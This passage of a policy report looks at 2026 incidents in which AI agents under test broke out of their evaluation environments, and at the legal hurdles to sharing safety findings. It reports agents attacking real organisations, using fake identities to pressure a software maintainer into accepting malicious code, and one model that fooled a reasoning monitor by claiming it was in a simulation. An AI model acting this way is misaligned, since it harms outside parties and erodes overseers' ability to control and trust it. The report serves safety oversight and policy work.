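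Anthropic found these incidents on 24 July, and the earliest dated from April. The first two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records of tests and training and found no others as severe (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but revised that view in September after its researchers replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. Mythos 5 still attacked when given clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped only by luck, because it carried on in most of the replays. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Honest,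 precise instructions therefore help with some models, but testers cannot count on a model to detect that it has left the exercise and stop.

### A test with deliberate internet access

A sealed environment would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. UK AISI, however, deliberately left internet access open in a hacking challenge so that its agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in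 several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which here goes from about 4.5% to 14.4%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

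The average also combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). UK AISI reported none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

None of these figures measures how often agents cross the line in ordinary use, such as sorting a company's mail, where none of the following test conditions apply. UK AISI had switched off the filters that customers' versions have, and it had given the agents a hacking task without telling them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also crossed the line in runs where they had what they needed.

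The rate in Anthropic's first search was six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, which is almost 2,000 times lower than UK AISI's figure. The two rates are not comparable, because UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained it. A partner that publishes such a rate should therefore state whether the agent had internet access and whether it could solve the task legitimately, in addition to the settings that the NAAIMES guide lists.

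### One contractor, four developers

In early August, Meta announced that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had got into an outside service during a test, after the testing firm Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to The News, citing Reuters. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that OpenAI also attributed an incident to a misconfiguration at Irregular.

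Google was the last developer to disclose, confirming on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, that its model Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that one of the three had the same name as the test's fictional company. Constantin (2026) notes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had told all four developers in late July.

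Google said it had stayed silent because Gemini had stopped by itself each time and the safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Stopping after a break-in is better than continuing, but whatever should have kept Gemini offline had already failed.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had checked whether any real company used the scenario's fictional name, but they missed a little-known website, which several customers' models then attacked. That account fits Anthropic's first incident, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. The discrepancy matters to all of Irregular's customers, because withdrawing one scenario would not be enough if others also had an open internet connection.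 Irregular says it has fixed all the known issues.

Developers have good reasons to use the same contractor. Anthropic says outside partners offer more varied environments than it could build alone. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and delivers results in two or three days. Each developer would find that hard to match with its own staff. Sharing a contractor also spreads repairs quickly. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and the other developers knew by the end of the month.

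Whether sharing a test environment makes testing safer depends on who inspects it. Suppose each environment has a 5% chance of containing an unnoticed opening, and a careful inspection finds four out of five openings. If four developers each inspect their own environment, each has a 1% risk of a remaining opening, so the chance that at least one of them has one is about 4%. If they share one environment and all four inspect it independently, the risk falls to 0.05 × 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or about 1 in 12,500. The real benefit would be smaller, because inspectors tend to miss some of the same things. But if each developer assumes that another has done the inspection, the risk stays at 5%, and any opening affects all four.

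### Duties to settle before a run

The contractor builds the test environment, so the contractor should seal it. Someone from another organisation should then try to break out of it before any test begins. Since August, Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of such practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the environment should by default connect only to the model, and that testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for a way out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. In a shared scheme, the partners could take turns running this check, each giving the others a signed record of it.

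The same inspector should confirm that the agent can solve the task as intended. Both Anthropic and UK AISI concluded that an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the exercise. The contractor can register the web addresses of invented companies so that nobody else can own them. This would also let the partners use realistic names, which they need to keep the agent from recognising the test.

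Next, the partners agree on what the agent may do and who may remove its safeguards. Anthropic now wants testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. The developer should name who is responsible for deciding to switch off filters. In an August letter to Meta, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester questioned how the company authorises reduced safeguards during tests (Blunt Rochester's Senate office, 2026).

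Monitoring a hacking test is hard because the agent is supposed to behave suspiciously. Irregular says that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations led to an incident, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of real incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 100,000 runs with ten incidents, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones, so about 1 in 100 alarms would be real.

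The problem is much easier in a sealed environment, where any traffic to the outside is a reason to stop, whatever the agent is doing. Traffic is also a more reliable signal than the agent's explanations. A monitor Anthropic tried, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably in tests.

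The person monitoring the test needs authority to stop every run without first asking the developer or the contractor. UK AISI's staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of an alert on 28 July. But the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from the institute's general security monitoring because the test had no monitor of its own. There was also time to intervene in Anthropic's cases, where each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

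If an agent gets out of the test environment, whoever notices first should warn the affected organisation. When several developers share an environment, each may assume that another has already done so. The contractor is best placed to keep a single list of who has contacted whom, because it can see which customers' models reached the same target. The partners should also collect emergency contacts for software libraries and hosting companies in advance. Anthropic sent its warnings three days after finding the incidents, and by the time of its announcement it had still not managed to reach one of the three organisations. UK AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

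These measures take money and time, and a contractor that promises results in two or three days has little of either to spare for inspections. It would be reasonable for the contractor to include sealing the test in its fee and for the developer to pay for live monitoring, since the developer chose to remove the safeguards. Both could pay into a reserve that covers an outsider's repairs immediately, before anyone works out who was at fault. Without such an agreement, a small company that never knew about the test might have to sue two much larger ones. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible rule for every partner because nobody following it would leave a task for someone else.

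### Pauses and repairs

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs. Internal tests resumed after a short break. External tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for several weeks, and Reuters reported on 31 August that they had restarted with the new practices in place. In the meantime, Anthropic checked its internal tests and found more configuration errors that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in to outside systems. It also moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation.

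UK AISI now requires a specific justification before it gives an agent internet access. It is also adding finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action during the run, and checks that tasks are solvable. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and plans to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching address at any time. It also plans to write down each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which most directly addresses the misunderstanding with Anthropic.

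Pausing external tests also forces a developer to rely on its own results or delay its release. If several developers depend on one contractor, a fault there can interrupt external testing at all of them. A scheme that shares a test environment should therefore keep a second one ready, built and inspected by different people.

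## What stops results from passing between developers and governments

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its agent can repair it for its own customers. Other companies whose agents share the fault won't learn of it unless someone warns them, and a government agency that deals with all the developers is well placed to do so. Governments also know things that developers don't, such as the methods of foreign hackers. Developers and government testers already share some of this knowledge with each other under existing agreements, but most of what they share concerns attacks and weapons.

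### What the testing agreements cover

By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five US developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 later got into an outside service during a test.

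According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, CAISI may test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so officials can use secret questions. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models.

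Microsoft signed with UK AISI at the same time. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the British work covers high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how conversational systems affect people in sensitive situations, and the American work includes joint work on tests for "unexpected behaviors, misuse pathways, and failure modes". Both could reveal accidental harms, such as a chatbot unintentionally giving harmful advice to a distressed person. OpenAI has also worked with UK AISI since at least 2025.

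Even so, these agreements mainly cover national security, and many accidents have nothing to do with it. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A test of hacking skill or knowledge about pathogens would not have caught that. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when they book a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes it made along the way.

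NIST's announcement also doesn't mention any duty for developers to tell CAISI about accidents they discover themselves. The agreements work better for answering the government's questions about a model than for revealing what a developer knows but the government hasn't thought to ask about.

### Trade secrets

Suppose a developer finds that its office agent sometimes deletes shared folders when two users give it conflicting instructions. A full warning to the government would include transcripts of the agent's steps, the training change that seems to have caused the fault, and the names of the customers who lost files.

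Rivals would pay for the second item and possibly the third. Under US law, information counts as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a careless disclosure can destroy its legal protection as well as its commercial value. People also move between companies and government. Collin Burns, whom the administration pushed out as CAISI's director after four days in April 2026, had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports that he had given up Anthropic shares to take the job, but that White House officials still worried about his ties to the company. A competitor might also have worried, for commercial reasons, about what he would read in its files and where he would work next.

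Federal officials who reveal a company's trade secrets without authority commit a crime, which gives developers some assurance. The agreement can add a log of who opened each file, a rule that staff may use the material only for safety work, and a waiting period before an official can join a competitor. Often the simplest solution is to leave the secret out. For example, a hospital that uses the agent needs to know that conflicting instructions can trigger a deletion, but not how the developer trained the model.

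### Public-records requests

Once the warning reaches an agency, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the main test has been whether the company customarily and actually keeps the information private. The folder transcripts would probably qualify, but the agency decides first and a court may review its decision, so the developer cannot be certain when it sends the transcripts that they will be exempt.

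A current dispute suggests that the government will strongly resist releasing such information. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about a White House framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's reply of 30 October. The records included 28 messages to AI companies (46 pages) about which "trusted partners" could use an unreleased model. The government withheld them all, partly because it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

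That reply could reassure a developer that fears a records request, though Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on it. The exemptions don't prevent leaks, and an agency can't use them to refuse a subpoena from Congress as it can a journalist's request.

### Lawsuits and investigations

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has yet tested that claim, but a company lawyer who reads it will probably advise engineers to write less down, because any written record of a fault could be cited as another incident.

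Federal investigators also give developers reason to worry that what they share will be used against them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A few days later President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that one of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. A developer that speaks frankly to the group is therefore also speaking to the head of an agency that could take it to court. There is no public sign that the FTC has used information shared with the group against a developer, but a cautious company will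 plan for the possibility.

A government can also punish a developer without going to court. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Anthropic kept its agreement with CAISI throughout, but a company in that position might hesitate to share an embarrassing result that it could legally withhold.

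One remedy is to send reports to a body with no power to punish, and to bar anyone from using a voluntary report as evidence against the company that made it. Aviation and medicine already use this kind of legal promise, called a safe harbour. It should protect the report but not the underlying facts, so a customer whose folders vanished could still sue and ask the court for the logs. If the safe harbour covered the logs too, a developer could keep damaging evidence from a victim by attaching it to a report.

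### Competition law

Suppose the developer also warns two rivals, and all three agree to delay their next agents until they have fixed the fault. The delay might well make customers safer, but competition authorities look for agreements among competitors to hold back products, and the companies would have to show that safety wasn't a pretext. Even without an agreement, a warning could reveal a launch date or the name of a large customer.

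Developers can manage the competition-law risk of sharing warnings. They can share only technical facts, send them through a neutral body that removes dates, prices and customers' names, and decide separately how to respond. In the United States, they can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. A joint delay carries more legal risk, so a scheme that includes one should rely on an order from a government agency or a specific exemption from competition law.

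### When disclosing a bad result pays

An example with invented figures illustrates the combined effect of these obstacles. The developer of the office agent has repaired the fault in its own product and is deciding whether to tell the government. Disclosure would cost it *D* = $20 million in lawsuits and lost contracts. If it says nothing, the fault has a probability *p* = 10% of becoming public anyway, perhaps through a former employee. The cost would then be *L* = $100 million, because customers would also be angry about the silence.

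A company that only wants to minimise its expected costs discloses if

*D* < *pL*.

Here *pL* is $10 million, so the developer keeps quiet, which saves it $10 million on average. If a warning would have spared other companies' customers $60 million in lost work, those customers bear that loss, and the developer's calculation doesn't include it.

A safe harbour lowers *D*. If nobody could use the report in court, disclosure might cost only $8 million, mostly from customers who leave anyway. Since $8 million is less than $10 million, the developer would disclose. A reporting duty raises the cost of silence by adding a fine, *F*, if a hidden fault comes to light. The developer then discloses if

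*D* < *p*(*L* + *F*), or *F* > *D*/*p* − *L*.

With *D* at $20 million, the fine has to exceed $100 million. The table shows how either rule, and both together, change the choice.

| Rule | Chance of exposure | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $20m | $10m | Silence |
| Safe harbour | 10% | $8m | $10m | Disclosure |
| Duty with a $150m fine | 10% | $20m | $25m | Disclosure |
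| Safe harbour | 2% | $8m | $2m | Silence |
| Duty with a $150m fine | 2% | $20m | $5m | Silence |
| Both | 2% | $8m | $5m | Silence |

If the chance of exposure falls to 2%, both rules together are too weak. The fine would have to exceed $300 million with the safe harbour and $900 million without it. Raising the chance of exposure may be easier than raising fines that far. Embedded evaluators and protection for employees who speak to them would both raise that chance.

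A duty to report can also discourage testing. A developer that never looks for the fault cannot be fined for hiding it, so in the 10% case not looking has an expected cost of $10 million, while finding the fault and reporting it costs $20 million. With a safe harbour, finding and reporting it costs $8 million, which gives the developer a small incentive to look. Developers also have another reason to test that these figures leave out, because an unrepaired fault is more likely to surface than a repaired one. A law that imposes a reporting duty should therefore come with a safe harbour, a duty to test, or both.

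Real managers do not know *p*. A manager who expects to leave the company before the fault surfaces may treat *p* as zero.

### The US law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing the United States has to such a safe harbour. It protects companies from lawsuits, including those under competition law, for sharing signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or one another. It also exempts the shared information from public-records requests and restricts regulators' use of it against the company that shared it.

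Congress originally passed the act for ten years. *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that it lapsed briefly during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September and then to 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter in which 35 business groups asked Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill includes one.

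The main obstacle to renewing the law is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee. He will accept a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social-media companies to remove speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Gary Peters, the committee's leading Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with a cybersecurity agency also called CISA. Trump administration officials have also asked for a straightforward renewal.

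On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a bill to fund the government past the 11th. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the defence bill may form part of it, but that negotiators had not yet agreed on a text. The ten-year renewal could therefore pass within days, or the law could get another short extension or lapse. The renewal's chances may improve in 2027. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, so Paul will lose the chair.

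The repeated lapses seem to have done less damage than one might expect. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attacks. He told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. Most organisations have yet to start sharing information about AI accidents, so the uncertainty may matter more for them than for the alliance's members.

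The 2015 act also matters for GOLD EAGLE, a Treasury Department clearinghouse in which companies and agencies use AI to find and patch software weaknesses. Industry associations wrote in July that the administration itself says the programme depends on the act.

Even if the act were permanent, it would cover only some accidents. It protects information such as security weaknesses, ways of defeating security controls, and unauthorised efforts to damage or get into a computer system. The methods that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face would probably qualify. A report that a triage assistant had read chest pain as a sign of low risk would not, because the error doesn't involve computer security. Lawyers could argue either way about the folder-deleting agent.

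Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update. He gives the example of distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its answers. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House bill would add a definition of AI and require the government to maintain the ability to share threat information in real time. These changes would still be for defending against attackers.

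An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, has no expiry date. When companies voluntarily submit information about the security of systems such as power grids, the law shields it from public-records requests and limits its use in civil lawsuits. But the law applies to submissions to the Department of Homeland Security, so a developer that sent a warning only to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, could not count on the protection. Congress could close both gaps by extending the 2015 act's protections to AI accidents and near misses and naming CAISI as a recipient.

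### Details that would help an attacker

An accident report can also show readers how to cause the same harm deliberately. If a pair of conflicting requests makes the office agent delete a folder, anyone who reads the exact wording can use it to destroy a competitor's files. The evaluators' full report on OpenAI's monitoring system posed the same problem.

Classified testing lets a developer pass such details to the government with less risk of a leak. It then creates a problem at the other end, because most hospital administrators have no security clearance. The solution is to write the warning in several versions at the outset, so that nobody has to negotiate later over what to cut. For the office agent, they might look like this:

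| Recipient | What the warning contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | Full transcripts, the exact trigger, affected versions of the model | Customers' documents |
| Other developers | A description of the trigger and a test for it | Training methods, launch plans, customers' names |
| Organisations that use the agent | Affected versions, what to switch off, how to recover folders | The exact trigger, until a repair is available |
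| The public | What happened, roughly how many people it affected, whether the developer has fixed it | The exact trigger and trade secrets |

The developer should also set a date for publishing the withheld trigger. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to repair a weakness before they publish it. Such a deadline protects customers during the repair and prevents the developer from withholding the trigger indefinitely by calling it hazardous.

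### The unpublished US testing framework

Governments withhold information as well. At the start of August 2026, the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release, but described it only in general terms. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out Protect Democracy's complaint that outsiders did not know what the framework contained, which companies took part, or what law it rested on. The group sued four government bodies on 1 September to enforce its records request.

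The White House argued that parts of the process had to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption* also quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." According to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, the framework itself was not classified, but a set of benchmarks for deciding which models are advanced enough to review was.

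Protect Democracy had narrowed its request by mid-September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement. The government nevertheless withheld all 30 records it had found, in a letter of 30 October. The records were the messages about trusted partners, the seven-page framework, and a seven-page draft executive order on AI security. For the framework, the government cited the 2015 cyber act, the confidentiality of internal deliberations, and national security, writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage". The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so either officials classified the framework after the summer, or the earlier description of it was wrong or incomplete.

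Some of the secrecy is justified. Developers could train their models to pass benchmarks they had seen, and spies could use a list of the companies with early access to a powerful hacking model. But a developer that has not joined needs to know what it would have to submit, and a hospital needs to know whether anyone reviews the models it buys for the risk of accidents or only for their use as weapons. Publishing the terms for taking part, the kinds of model covered and the number of reviews would not reveal the benchmark questions or the companies with early access.

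TecnoAndroid points to another problem. When a model breaks into an outside company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the public can't tell whether the government's review was unfinished, used outdated tests or never took place. Each fault would need a different fix, so investigators need access to the review's history even if the public does not get it.

TecnoAndroid also describes how hard it is to decide which models to cover. A narrow definition would let risky systems through, and a broad one could leave depleted agencies with more models than they can properly assess. The administration has not published its definition, so outsiders cannot judge how it has weighed these risks.

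### CAISI's silence and independence

CAISI, which the administration renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, has stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed in safety tests. Members of Congress began asking why in August. No official explanation has appeared, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre in November. By contrast, the US agency that crash-tests cars publishes its results so that buyers can compare cars.

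Lack of money and leadership may partly explain the problem. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Chris Fall became director after Burns was removed but resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. As of May, CAISI also had no permanent legal standing, and Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. Its work therefore depends heavily on whoever runs the department.

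Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters say that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because the officials who learn that an agent is unsafe would have the power to act on the finding and could also withhold it from everyone else.

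The arrangement may also make developers more careful about what they submit if they believe that political staff as well as engineers will see test results, particularly if they already have a dispute with the White House. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is presenting model safety as a national-security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

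Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing has if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. CAISI can do at least two things that a hired evaluator can't easily do: use classified information, and compare unreleased models from five competitors without depending on any of them for income. It still depends on them for access, because the agreements are voluntary. A law that fixed its budget, gave its director a set term and required a public summary within, say, 60 days of a model's release would protect its findings and its staff. Officials could still keep hazardous details in a classified annex.

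Secrecy can also divide allied governments. The US government has reportedly asked developers to let it test new models before UK AISI sees them. An obvious motive would be to learn of a dangerous capability before any foreign government does. How much this limits UK AISI's testing depends on the release date. If a developer allows 20 business days for all government testing and CAISI takes the first 15, UK AISI has only five. Sequential testing would do less harm if CAISI handed over its logs as soon as it finished, because UK AISI could then concentrate on what CAISI had missed. Parallel testing would be even better for catching errors, as the first joint exercise showed.

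### Warnings among developers

Developers can also warn one another directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (such as ways around a model's safeguards), threats (such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Microsoft, a member, also uses the Forum to develop common evaluation methods.

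The agreement is a contract among companies, and governments are not parties to it, so CAISI or UK AISI learns of a warning only if a member chooses to pass it on. This makes it easier for companies to speak frankly, because an engineer can describe a weakness to peers at another company without creating a government record. But an agency that hears about a fault from one developer can't tell whether the others already know, and might spend weeks testing for something they have already found.

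The agreement's categories fit attacks better than accidents. A jailbreak that works on several models clearly belongs in the exchange. The folder-deleting agent might count as a vulnerability if members read the word broadly, but an agent that sends the police a false tip involves no attacker, theft or capability that most people would call dangerous. Competition law may also discourage members from sharing accident reports. The 2015 act, while it is in force, protects members that exchange information about cyber threats, but it may not protect them when they exchange ordinary accident reports.

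The Forum could address the first problem by adding accidents and near misses as a fourth category, with a short form that records what the agent was doing, what went wrong and how another developer could test for it. A copy without trade secrets could go to CAISI and UK AISI at the same time. Companies outside the Forum would still need a way to hear about the fault. A vendor that adapts a member's model for hospital triage, for example, is not a party to the agreement, so its contract with the developer should require the developer to pass on any warning that affects the model.

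## How aviation, nuclear power and medicine got rivals to share safety information

Airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals also have secrets and reputations to protect, and US schemes to make them share safety information go back fifty years. Four of those schemes, two in aviation, one in nuclear power and one in hospitals, have a long enough record to judge. Aviation and nuclear power each had a serious failure of oversight while their schemes were running.

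### Reports to NASA instead of the regulator

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. That December TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United had shared its warning only within the company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and received no reports in the first six months. Linda Connell, a former director of the system that replaced it, told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that the pilots' union had refused to accept the FAA as the recipient. NASA, which studies flight but cannot punish pilots, took over in April 1976 and was soon receiving about 400 reports a month. The change of recipient may not fully explain the increase, because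 the FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can submit reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, as proof of submission, and destroys the original report. Fewer than 20% of reports go into a public database, without names, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

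FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, such as from radar. It can then record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
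- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA has no power to remove hazards itself, so it sends each alert to someone who does. For example, after a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one.

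These numbers partly reflect how much people fly. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. The numbers do not show how many accidents the system has prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how often mistakes happen.

### Pooled airline data

The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, two national commissions called that year for an 80% cut in the accident rate by 2007. CAST's main source of data is now the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which combines government records with information that companies volunteer. These companies account for 99% of US commercial airline operations, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). CAST looks for risks in the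 data and designs measures to reduce them, which airlines adopt voluntarily. ASIAS then tracks whether the measures work.

For example, voluntary reports showed that alarms meant to warn pilots when they fly too close to the ground sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to ignore them. Analysts worked out what was setting off the alarms, CAST developed two remedies, and pilots then reported fewer false alarms. A single airline with only its own reports might have blamed its crews or equipment.

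The measures are voluntary, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and they can increase their surveillance of any airline that has not. However, the transport department's inspector general, DOT OIG (2021), found that the FAA did not give its inspectors national trend information from the pooled data, although this information could have improved their oversight.

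The FAA reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". A worldwide comparison gives a rough idea of how much might have happened anyway. ScienceBlog reports a study led by Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that the risk of death per passenger boarding has fallen by about 7% a year. Over ten years, that would be a reduction of

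1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 52%.

The US fall of 83% in ten years works out to about 16% a year, which is faster than the long-run world trend. CAST may explain part of the difference, but other changes in US aviation may also have contributed.

The calculation also rests on few events. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents and a fatality risk of 13.9 "full planeload equivalents", where a crash that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload. That averages about 0.6 planeloads a year, so the loss of one full airliner in 2008 would have exceeded the average annual total and made the decade look much worse. Pooling data probably helped, but these figures cannot show how much.

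### Confidential reviews of nuclear plants

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the operators recognised that the actions of any one of them affected them all. Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, and members' dues pay for most of its budget, now about $110 million a year.

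INPO reviews each plant about every two years. The largest reviews involve 18 to 25 specialists, some on loan from other operators. They inspect maintenance, interview managers and watch the plant's staff deal with simulated emergencies. At the closing meeting, the team gives the operator's chief executive the plant's score, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). INPO began giving chief executives private assessments in 1983 and later converted them to numerical scores.

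The reviews are confidential, and operators do not see each other's results. But operators do share information about equipment failures and other operating experience through INPO, which expects them not to use it for commercial advantage.

A bad score has consequences even though the public never sees it. Chief executives run INPO's board, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to their involvement and to harsh private criticism. Nearly all US nuclear plants buy their property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). NEIL is a mutual, so its customers own it and share one another's losses. NEIL reads INPO's reviews and, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, considers the score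 when it sets insurance costs. INPO can also suspend a member, which would make insurance harder to get, but by 2007 it had never needed to.
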